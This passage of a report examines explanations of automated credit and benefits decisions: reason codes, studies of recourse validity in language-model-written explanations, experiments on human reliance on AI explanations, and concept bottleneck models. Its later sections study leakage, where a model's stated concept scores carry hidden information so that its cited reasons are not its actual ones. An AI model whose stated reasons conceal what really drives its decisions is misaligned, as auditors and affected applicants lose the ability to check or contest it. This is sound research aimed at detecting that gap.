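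Fixed lists can also encourage companies to pick the safest entries, because they know in advance which those are. Ranucci and colleagues suggest that a broad catch-all may be the safer choice for a platform that fears enforcement. If a lender's model produces six real reasons for denying an applicant, the lender could likewise report only the four that sound most ordinary. All four would be true, and an auditor would see nothing unusual in the table of reported reasons.

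Prose doesn't prevent this, as the template answers about legal images show. But codes make it easy to gather all the uses of a suspicious reason and compare them with other records. *The End of Intuition-Based High-Crime Areas* examined the reason "high-crime area" with data on over two million stops by New York police. An auditor of a lender could start with the most common code. If applicants denied for "insufficient income" earn about as much, relative to the loans they requested, as approved applicants, income probably isn't the main reason for many of those denials.

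## Can a correct reason still mislead the person who acts on it?

In the study of 20 language models described earlier, Arunkumar describes a family applying for US public housing. The family has net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone bars admission. The language model Gemma-4-12B wrote an explanation that named the assets and cited the right regulation but left out the home. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the housing authority will turn it down again because of the home.

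The reasons in the explanation are true, and an auditor who checked them against the rules would find that the asset limit applied. But the explanation lacks recourse validity. An explanation has this property if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while the person still asks for the same thing. The requirement that the request stay the same excludes advice such as telling a student who was refused one kind of grant to apply for another.

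### When one reason is enough

It is possible to work out from the rules alone whether a single correct reason will do. Arunkumar defines a reason as a smallest set of facts that guarantees a denial, whatever the other facts are. To get approved, a person has to break every such set by changing at least one fact in each. If *R*₁ to *R*ₖ are the reasons and *C* is the set of cited facts that the person can change without changing the request, then

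the explanation has recourse validity if and only if *C* shares at least one fact with each of *R*₁, …, *R*ₖ

Mathematicians call such a *C* a hitting set. Suppose a lender has three rules:

- Deny anyone with a short credit history and high utilization.
- Deny anyone with high utilization and a recent late payment.
- Deny anyone with a recent bankruptcy.

An applicant with a short history, high utilization and a late payment breaks the first two rules. Both reasons include high utilization, and lowering it would satisfy both rules, so a letter that gives either reason is enough. If the applicant also has a recent bankruptcy, that adds a third reason that shares no fact with the other two, and no single reason is enough.

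Even in the easier case, the applicant could read the first reason and decide to wait until their credit history is longer, but the second rule would still lead to a denial. Recourse validity requires only that some change to the cited facts would reverse the decision, so the applicant may choose a change that doesn't.

### Seven rule systems

Arunkumar applied this test to seven rule systems. Two control access to documents and code repositories, two decide which software may run on a computer cluster, and three cover eligibility for food assistance, public housing and federal student aid. In six of them, 95% to 100% of the denials with several reasons had no single correct reason that gave recourse. The exception was the system for code repositories, where the reasons all shared a fact about the user's role.

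These figures give equal weight to every possible combination of facts. Under the food assistance rules, 2,176 of the 3,108 combinations that lead to denial have two or more reasons. Real applicants aren't spread evenly across these combinations, so a much smaller share of them may have more than one reason. The rules themselves create the problem for those who do, since most disqualifying conditions apply regardless of the others.

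The 20 models wrote 141,750 explanations under various prompts. The default prompt asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. On the sample of denials with several reasons, five frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave recourse 92% to 99% of the time. Open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters ranged from 44% to 97%, and smaller ones from 23% to 70%. The results got worse as the number of independent reasons rose:

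| Independent reasons | 11 small open models | Same models, asked to name every rule | Four open models with reasoning turned on | Five frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

Reasoning before answering raised the overall scores of the four open models in the table from 40–77% to 89–99%. On the 34 hardest denials, more reasoning effort raised Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 76% to 93%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 76% to 78%.

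Asking for every rule raised the scores of all 14 open models that had scored below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. The explanations became longer, and most of the small models also cited more facts that were irrelevant to the denial. An explanation that cited every fact the applicant could change would always have recourse validity but be almost useless, so recourse validity needs to be paired with a measure of irrelevant facts. Asking three small models to tell the person exactly what to change made almost no difference.

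### Checks that miss the failure

The usual way to check an explanation is to ask whether its reasons are correct. Arunkumar measured how well such checks separate explanations that give recourse from those that don't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the small models, checking that the explanation named a rule that had applied scored 0.93 on denials with one reason but 0.49 on denials with several. Of the explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason, 37% would have left a person who acted on them still denied. Counting the facts an explanation cited was a better guide, at 0.75.

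Language models acting as judges had the same weakness when asked whether the reasons were correct. Three judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a high mark for correctness, and these marks scored only 0.56 to 0.62 at detecting recourse. When asked whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, Gemma-4-31B 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67. An auditor who wants to use a judge should therefore ask it about the outcome, and should first test it on cases with known answers.

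Recourse validity is a lenient standard, because an explanation can cite the right facts and still recommend the wrong changes. Arunkumar had 13 models write explanations to the person who made the request, then applied the changes the models suggested. Depending on the model, 37% to 95% of the explanations had recourse validity, but the advice worked in only 8% to 56% of cases. These figures are less certain than the others, because a language model extracted the suggested changes and nobody checked its work by hand.

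### Short lists and short letters

A list of codes can fail in the same way. US guidance discourages lenders from giving more than four reasons. An applicant who breaks five unrelated rules could receive four accurate codes, correct all four problems and still be denied.

Applicants have more ways to pass a points scorecard, because a strong factor can make up for a weak one. But improving only the factors on a short list may still not be enough. In the earlier scorecard example, the applicant had 105 points and people who barely passed averaged 160. A notice with two reasons would name utilization and delinquency. Raising both to that group's average would add 37 points, for a total of 142, which is still 18 points below the group's average total.

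A free-form explanation can include any number of reasons, but its writer may still give only one. In Gemma's explanation, the family's assets ruled it out "regardless of other qualifying factors", which makes the assets sound like the only obstacle. Limiting the number of sentences also has much the same effect as limiting the number of codes. When three small models wrote for the applicant instead of an audit log but were still limited to four sentences, their rate of recourse validity changed by no more than 4 points. Removing the limit added 10 to 25 points.

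Arunkumar recommends that explanations of eligibility decisions include either every reason or a statement that more than one applies. The statement would add only one line, so it would fit on a coded notice as easily as in a letter. The family wouldn't learn about the home from it, but they would know to ask before spending their savings.

### What a list of reasons takes for granted

Naming every reason doesn't guarantee that a person can act on them. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identified four assumptions behind the belief that a short list of factors helps people:

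- **Each factor corresponds to something a person can do.** An applicant who reads that their income is too low might take a better-paid job. The move resets their length of employment, and the lender may deny them again because of that.
- **The data alone show how to compare factors.** One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in a job, and another's might make it $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same person different reasons, and neither figure reflects how hard each change would be for that person.
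- **The decision is separate from the rest of life.** Staying in a job to build up length of employment is bad advice for someone who needs the health insurance that a new job offers.
- **The model is stable, more of a good thing always helps, and the only outcomes are yes and no.** Lenders retrain their models, and someone who follows the advice may qualify only for a loan at an interest rate they would never accept.

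In the job example, the decision depended on both income and length of employment, but the explanation named only income, so the applicant didn't know to preserve their length of employment. If they had waited for a raise, both factors would have improved, and a smaller raise might have been enough.

Barocas and colleagues also point out that choosing what to disclose gives the lender power. A lender that explains how to qualify for a loan has to choose which interest rate the explanation covers, and it could choose the most profitable one. At a minimum, Barocas and colleagues want the law to make lenders disclose how they generate their explanations.

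### How often notices name something useful

Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often the factors on a notice would help if the applicant changed them. They give each feature a score:

responsiveness = feasible changes to the feature that lead to approval / all feasible changes to it

In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor applies for credit. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval and scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

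The researchers trained models on three public credit datasets. For each denied applicant, they tested every change except impossible ones, such as getting younger, so the results overstate what people can do. The table shows the results for boosted trees. Its last column gives the share of notices listing four features chosen by SHAP in which changing any one of those features alone would not have led to approval.

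| Dataset | One change is enough | Only several changes together work | Nothing works | SHAP notices with no useful feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity loans | 25.3% | 21.6% | 53.1% | 82.3% |
| German Credit | 68.2% | 20.0% | 11.8% | 99.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 76.0% | 12.5% | 11.5% | 43.3% |

Only some of these failures are due to SHAP. In the FICO data, about 75% of denied applicants couldn't have gained approval by changing any one feature, so any notice would have counted as a failure. Among applicants who could have gained approval with one change, SHAP missed all the useful features for about 30% in the FICO data and a quarter in Give Me Some Credit. In German Credit, where applicants can change only 9 of the 36 features, it missed them for almost all of them.

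The test is also stricter than recourse validity, which lets a person change all the cited facts at once. A notice that cites four features fails this test if changing all four together would reverse the decision but changing any one alone would not. That is appropriate for a reader who picks one item from the list, but harsh for a notice meant to be read as a whole.

Leaving unchangeable features such as age off the notice reduced the failures to 67.3% in German Credit, but only to 79.6% in the FICO data. Even when people could change a feature in principle, doing so often wouldn't have changed the outcome for the person who received the notice.

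US rules let a notice name a useful feature without saying which way to change it or by how much, which can mislead the applicant. In a version of Give Me Some Credit with exact figures, one applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66%, but not at 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could have gained approval by changing income alone only if they earned at least 581 less. Barocas and colleagues doubt that anyone would let a real credit model learn that lower income helps. Lenders can prevent such results by constraining the direction of a feature's effect, as the Wells Fargo researchers recommended, but that doesn't tell applicants how much to change the feature.

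### When vague reasons help

More specific advice isn't always better for the person following it. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) had 100 people act as career counselors for students rejected for internships. Each rejection letter either ranked the three most important skills, like a list of reason codes, or gave one exact set of skill levels that would have been enough. The participants then chose courses to help the student succeed on a second application in as few semesters as possible.

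The two kinds of letter led to similar success rates, 77.2% with the ranked list and 78.5% with the exact levels. When the course timetable made the exact advice slow to follow, participants with the ranked list found quicker plans, averaging 2.47 semesters compared with 2.90 for those with the exact advice, most of whom simply followed it. Even so, 74% of participants preferred the exact advice.

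The ranked list worked because the hiring model added up the skills, so a student could make up for weakness in one with strength in another. Students could also improve every skill, and more was always better. The family in the housing case can't offset one factor with another, since no reduction in its assets makes up for owning a home. The experiment is good evidence for short lists when factors trade off against each other, but it doesn't test denials with several independent grounds.

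### Reasons nobody can change

Cheon and colleagues propose that notices name only features that would lead to approval if changed on their own. If no change would help, they suggest that the lender withhold the explanation and alert the model's developers or a regulator. A US lender couldn't use this as its whole notice, because it must disclose the principal reasons whether or not the applicant can change them.

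*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contesting, which aims to change a past one. A reason that is useless for recourse can be essential for contesting. Barocas and colleagues warn that an explanation built around the easiest changes could hide that a decision depended mostly on race. Shanklin and colleagues add that people need reasons to find errors in their records. Learning about an old bankruptcy doesn't help someone plan a new application, but it does help if the bankruptcy is someone else's and the record needs correcting.

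A notice could serve both purposes by stating separately why the lender denied the application and what would change the result. For some applicants, the second part would have to say that no change within their power would help. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to identify these applicants that works with any model. The lender generates feasible changes at random and runs the model on each. If 299 changes produce no approvals, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of feasible changes would work, though the sample might have missed a rare route to approval. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) proposes checking whole groups of plausible applicants instead of one person at a time, which could reveal who would have no route to approval before a lender uses the model.

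Denials that applicants can't reasonably overcome may be common in public benefits too. Across the three benefit systems that Arunkumar examined, 45% to 86% of the fact combinations with several reasons for denial left no route to approval, because at least one reason rested on something the applicant couldn't reasonably change, such as citizenship. The study didn't measure whether the explanations that language models generate for applicants include this information.

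## Do people judge AI decisions better with codes or with prose?

Most of the tests described so far relied on calculations or on language models as readers. In practice, a loan officer may read the reasons before approving a model's recommendation, or an applicant may read them and decide whether to complain. Researchers have measured three effects of explanations on people:

- **Trust:** how confident people are in the system and how often they follow it.
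- **Error detection:** how often they reject its wrong decisions.
- **Prediction:** how well they can anticipate what it will do in another case.

These effects don't always occur together. An explanation that raises trust in both right and wrong decisions makes its reader less likely to catch the system's mistakes.

### Longer explanations and confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answers were correct. Each person judged 40 answers to academic or trivia questions. The researchers calculated how often a correct answer received a higher estimate than a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People who read the models' standard explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored 0.75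 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence.

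Expressions of doubt were more useful. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Prose can express doubt easily, but a list of codes could also include a line on how close the decision was.

Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they had few ways to check an explanation. A loan officer who can consult the applicant's file might do better.

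### Following wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers published their plan before collecting data. They asked 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them a response to each question from a fictional AI system called Theta. The participants didn't know that Theta was wrong half the time. They saw its answer alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with links to three sources, or with both the explanation and the links.

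| Theta's response | People correct when Theta was right | People correct when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.47 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.43 |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which partly explains the low numbers in the third column.

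Explanations raised agreement with Theta by 11.0 percentage points when it was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If *q* is the share of questions an AI system gets right, and these effects stay the same, then

change in people's accuracy (in points) = 11.0*q* − 4.6(1 − *q*)

This is positive whenever *q* is above about 29%. Explanations could therefore improve people's average accuracy while making them worse at catching errors. The experiment found no significant difference between the two increases, so 29% is only a rough illustration. A lender that employs officers specifically to catch the model's mistakes should care most about the third column, where sources helped but explanations didn't.

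Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question if there was no explanation, compared with 27.6% if there was one.

However, a detailed explanation can reveal a mistake by contradicting itself, which a reader couldn't see in a bare code. One of Theta's responses claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, so some of the difference may be due to the particular questions.

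Sources help only people who use them, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. In a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that those who reported relying more on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who reported relying less tended to use the underlying evidence. Explanations may encourage reliance, or people who already trust the AI may not bother with the evidence.

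The effect on accuracy was harder to detect when people could see the facts of each case. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of 20 cases, participants learned whether they were right.

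The researchers expected persuasive explanations to reduce accuracy but found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. An unplanned analysis suggested that much of this extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which would explain why accuracy didn't improve. People agreed with the AI less often when the explanation was extremely persuasive than when it was neutral, and they took longer, so there seems to be a limit to how much stronger language can sway readers.

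All three experiments that tested prose recruited members of the public through the website Prolific. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that expertise affects what people find convincing. A doctor may spot flaws in a technical explanation that persuades a patient, and an experienced loan officer might notice errors that these participants would miss.

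### Predicting the model's next answer

Before comparing templates with fluent sentences, Hong and Roth tested whether explanations help people predict a model's answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), they showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and an altered version of the question. One type of alteration turned "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" into the same question about a sports car. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered question, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it.

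| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Confidence rose sharply, but accuracy hardly changed. The effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6 across seven ways of altering the questions. The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for people as well as models is stronger than these numbers support. Some of the added confidence may have come from considering the question a second time.

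Explanations helped most when they stated a principle that also applied to the altered question. They could mislead when they included memorable but irrelevant details. One participant read that mail carriers have safer jobs than some other workers and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The researchers cite this as an example of an explanation that persuades without showing how the model will answer.

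Language models acting as readers gained much more than people did, about 15 to 30 points on average, but their predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. Random guesses on yes-or-no questions would match about half the time. The large gains that other experiments found with language-model readers may therefore not carry over to people.

Structured explanations can also be hard to use. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, had 340 people predict a model's classifications of wines or mushrooms from six attributes. Participants saw a weight for each attribute, a decision tree with exact thresholds, or both. The weights helped most with wine, where the attributes had fairly simple effects, and the rules helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were more complicated. People found the rules harder to apply from memory, and had more trouble working out how to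 change a classification than predicting one. A typical reason code includes neither a weight nor a threshold, so it would probably help less with either task.

### Prose compared with charts

The best results for prose come from *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), in which 68 people without data science training answered questions about a credit model. For each question, they saw one applicant's SHAP values as a chart and another's as a story written by GPT-4.

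| Task | Correct with story | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best summary of why the applicant got this rating | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict the effect of changing two features | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Make a credit decision (share agreeing with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The first may be unusually large because the researchers told GPT-4 to end each story with a summary, which would make it easier to choose the right one. The second is better evidence that the stories helped people understand the model. But a SHAP chart is a technical diagram, and a short list of reasons in plain words might have worked as well as a story.

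The 66 people in a separate survey also found the stories convincing in 93.2% of cases. But in the paper's example of a story about a loan applicant, GPT-4 wrote that the applicant lived in "their own house" when they actually rented their home.

The 30 participants in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) preferred explanations in words to decision trees, but made more mistakes in a row when they used the explanations in words.

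### The UK credit experiment

The largest experiment on credit explanations comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, showed 8,860 UK adults five imaginary credit card applications. Participants decided whether to accept or challenge each decision and earned money for correct judgments. They saw one of four types of explanation:

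- a table of all the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants
- a table of only the features that the algorithm had used, with their importance and direction
- a combination of the two
- the combination plus the exact decision rule

The second type is the closest to a list of reason codes. In the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the feature table for one rejected applicant had a single row. It listed four recent debt collection accounts as the most important information, with the note that they had reduced the chance of approval. The full data table also showed that the applicant earned £21,117 a year and was using 96% of their credit limit.

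On average, people judged decisions best with the full data table. The table helped them challenge faulty logic, such as when the algorithm failed to consider a relevant fact, but it made them worse at noticing when the algorithm had used incorrect data. People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident in challenging its decisions, but their judgment was worse on average.

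Belton and colleagues suggest two explanations. An error may be harder to spot among more information, and people who see how an algorithm works may check whether it followed its rule without asking whether the rule makes sense.

The experiment had only one application for each type of error, so the results may depend on details of those cases. The researchers also counted a decision as wrong if it conflicted with their own prediction of who would fall behind on payments, but real lenders consider more than the risk of missed payments.

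These results suggest that short lists are better for checking facts than for judging whether a decision was reasonable. But even the UK feature table included the applicant's figures, which a US reason code can leave out. If a lender recorded an applicant's monthly income as $2,400 instead of $4,200, the code "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" wouldn't reveal the mistake, while a letter or table that included the figure would.

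### What applicants make of reason codes

No published experiment appears to have given one group reason codes and another group free prose for the same decisions. The studies of prose compared it with no explanation or with charts and decision trees, and the UK study compared different tables. The internship experiment described earlier compared a ranked list of skills with one exact set of skill levels. Evidence that prose leads people to accept wrong answers therefore doesn't show that they would accept fewer with codes.

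Evidence on whether people who receive US credit notices understand the codes or act on them is also hard to find. Congress only predicted that applicants would benefit from learning the reasons. Most readers can probably guess whether a long "length of residence" helps or hurts an application, but they may have more trouble with "age of automobile".

A list may also narrow what people think to question. *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019) compared two groups of 50 people who wrote explanations for loan denials. One group saw examples of features that an AI system might use, and nobody in it gave a reason outside those examples. The other group saw no examples and gave a wide variety of reasons. The participants were not reading notices about their own loans, but if applicants treat a list of codes in the same way, few will ask about a factor that the lender left out.

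## Can a system be built so that its stated reasons are its actual ones?

Overseers have to check stated reasons because most systems can decide for one reason and state another. A designer can try to prevent this by making a fixed list of reasons part of the decision rule, so that the system first works out which listed reasons apply and then decides from those alone.

### Scorecards and rule engines

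A points scorecard's stated reasons are its actual ones, since only the listed factors earn points. The same is true of a rule engine, a program that stores rules such as "deny anyone with a bankruptcy in the past two years", checks them against the application and logs the ones that apply. The log entries are computed reasons, and an auditor can reproduce them by running the same rules on the same application.

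The log can still be incomplete. If the engine stops at the first rule that applies, it would log the housing applicants' assets as a reason but never check the rule about their home. It therefore has to check every rule before it reports. The log also doesn't record an officer's reason for overruling the engine.

The source of the facts is a harder problem. Rules work on entries such as "income: unstable", which a person or a model must first produce by reading the bank statements. If a language model makes that entry, the log correctly shows that the rule about unstable income applied, but not what led the model to classify the income as unstable.

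### From documents to named concepts

Concept bottleneck models extend the idea to inputs that rules can't read directly, such as photographs and text. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write them as

decision = *f*(*g*(*x*))

The first part, *g*, turns the raw input *x* into a score for each concept on a fixed list. The second part, *f*, turns those scores into a decision without access to *x*.

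Suppose a lender's model reads an applicant's documents and denies credit when the total is above 2:

| Concept | Score from *g* | Weight in *f* | Contribution | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable income | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.00 |
| Heavy debts | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Short credit history | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | | | 3.05 | 1.25 |

The first two contributions would be the reasons on the notice. A loan officer might see that the applicant does seasonal work and has earned the same amount every year for a decade. The officer can set the first score to zero, and *f* then approves the loan.

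Koh and colleagues tested such models on two tasks. One was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. The other was to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing color. They trained *g* and *f* either separately or together.

| Model | X-rays: typical error in the grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
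| Bottleneck, parts trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Bottleneck, parts trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy on birds, especially when the model's parts were trained separately, but not on x-rays, where radiologists already use these concepts to assign the grade.

Replacing two of the ten x-ray scores with radiologists' readings cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The researchers took these readings from existing records, so the result doesn't show how well a radiologist working with the model would choose which scores to correct.

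The contributions are easy to read only if *f* is simple. For birds, *f* was a weighted sum, like the one in the loan example. For x-rays, it was a small neural network, so ranking the concepts would again require dividing up the effects of interacting factors.

### Scores that carry more than their names

The researchers trained the parts of one of the x-ray models together and gave the final grade much more weight than the concepts. When they replaced this model's concept scores with the true values, its error rose slightly instead of falling. Its second part had apparently learned to rely on something in the scores other than the concepts.

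This is called leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of an image model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". In lending, the score for "unstable income" might be 0.71 for applicants from one neighborhood and 0.74 for those from another. The notice would cite unstable income either way, but the small difference in scores would affect who got the loan.

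In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that a model's concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are supposed to represent. They used images of handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The true value of both concepts was therefore always "no", which gives no information about whether a digit is odd or even. Yet a model that saw only the two concept scores identified digits as odd or even correctly 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

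The scores weren't all exactly zero, and the small differences between them tracked the main way the images varied. The researchers finished training the concept part before introducing the odd-or-even task, so leakage can happen even when a model learns the concepts and the decision separately.

In a second experiment, the correct answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the list included only two of them. When those two disagreed, the answer depended on the third. Someone who knew only the true values of the two listed concepts could therefore reach at most 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The bottleneck model reached 0.999 because its scores for the two listed concepts also carried information about the missing one.

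A coverage gap can therefore produce a false reason even in a system designed to prevent false reasons. Training can push a bottleneck model to act much like a loan officer who ticks the nearest code, because it rewards accurate decisions and the missing information can reach *f* only through the listed scores.

Rounding each score to yes or no removes most of the extra information it can carry. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), models with uninformative concepts predicted well from exact scores but fell to about 50% accuracy when the scores were rounded. Some information can still get through. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount about the images. Ten such answers can sort cases into 1,024 groups, and a model can learn which groups to deny.

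### Measuring the leak

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much a concept's score reveals about the correct answer beyond what the concept's true value would reveal:

leakage of concept *i* = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

Here *y* is the correct answer, *c*ᵢ is the concept's true value, and *ĉ*ᵢ is the model's score for that concept. *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the answer, and *I* is how much knowing the score or the true value reduces that uncertainty. If knowing the true value of "unstable income" removes 10% of the uncertainty about who will default, and knowing the model's score removes 25%, the leakage is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15.

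The problem doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on the same artificial data. Both got over 99% of the concepts and about 99% of the answers right. When the researchers replaced each model's concept scores with the true concept values, one model did as well as a model trained on true values, and the other did 30 percentage points worse.

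A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the following averages for four kinds of image model, each trained once:

| Kind of model | Leakage about the answer | Leakage about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding (a list of numbers per concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 |

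The energy-based model looks best because its concepts leak almost nothing, but that is only because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from those concepts.

An auditor therefore also needs to change the concepts and see how the decision responds. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) recommends both correcting wrong concepts and deliberately corrupting right ones, since a model that bypasses its bottleneck should respond less to either. However, a model could do well on the correction test and still leak. Some developers correct concepts at random during training so that the model will respond well to corrections later. On two of five datasets, Parisini and colleagues found signs that such models had learned to put extra information about the answer where a correction would bring it into use.

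Leakage scores also require the true value of each concept, so someone has to label a sample of cases by hand. Radiologists can do that for "bone spurs", but labeling "unstable income" would be harder because two loan officers might disagree about the same bank statements.

### Paying for a closed bottleneck

If the list lacks something important, closing the leak reduces accuracy. Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets and measured how accurately the true values of the remaining concepts predicted the answer. Accuracy fell from about 100% to 84% for both bird species and skin lesions, and to between 66% and 79% on three artificial datasets. Models that used exact scores instead of true values leaked more with the shorter lists in 14 of 15 comparisons.

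A concept embedding model seems to avoid this drawback. Its developers removed up to 90% of the bird attributes with almost no loss of accuracy. But if most of the listed reasons can be removed without affecting the decisions, the decisions can't have depended on them much.

Simplifying *f* can also increase leakage. A weighted sum can't express a rule that two problems count only when they occur together. When Parisini and colleagues gave models tasks with such interactions but allowed them only a weighted sum, leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons. A lender that chose a weighted sum to make its reasons easy to read could get less accurate reasons.

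They advise developers to start by predicting the answer from the true concept values, first with a weighted sum and then with more flexible formulas. If no formula is accurate enough, the list of concepts is probably incomplete. If nobody can add the missing concepts, they conclude that the task isn't suited to a concept bottleneck.

### Bottlenecks for language models

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built bottlenecks for classifying texts. ChatGPT generated 208 to 476 concepts for each task, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. A second program scored how closely each training text matched each concept. The researchers trained a small language model to reproduce those scores and classify texts using a weighted sum of them.

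| Accuracy | Movie reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | Encyclopedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| Bottleneck | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| Bottleneck after correcting the training scores | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |

The bottleneck barely reduces accuracy in the last row, but that result relies on a correction that uses the right answers. During training, the correction sets a concept's score to zero whenever ChatGPT proposed that concept for a different category from the text's own. "Overpriced" belongs to the negative category, so the model learns to score it at zero for a positive review that complains about the price. This design causes leakage, because the score then partly indicates that the review is negative.

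One of their own tests fits this reading. When they switched off "overpriced", 2,726 Yelp reviews changed from negative to positive. Another language model classified 79% of these as clearly calling something overpriced. In the other 564, either the concept had counted although the complaint was absent or unclear, or the checking model had missed the complaint. The middle row probably gives the better estimate of the loss, 1 to 5 percentage points.

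Another approach is to have a capable language model answer a fixed set of questions about each text and let a simple formula decide. Sun and colleagues describe an earlier system, Text Bottleneck Models, that used GPT-4 this way. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) has a language model score how well simple adjectives describe a post, and uses the scores to recognize hate speech. It argues for using adjectives because people can easily understand and verify them.

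This approach suits credit and hiring because the answers are claims about the file, not the model's own thinking. Anyone with the file can check, for example, whether the applicant changed jobs twice last year. A model that has read an applicant's name or religion might still answer borderline questions more harshly. A lender could reduce that risk by asking each question in a separate session and supplying only the documents needed to answer it.

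### An extra channel for everything else

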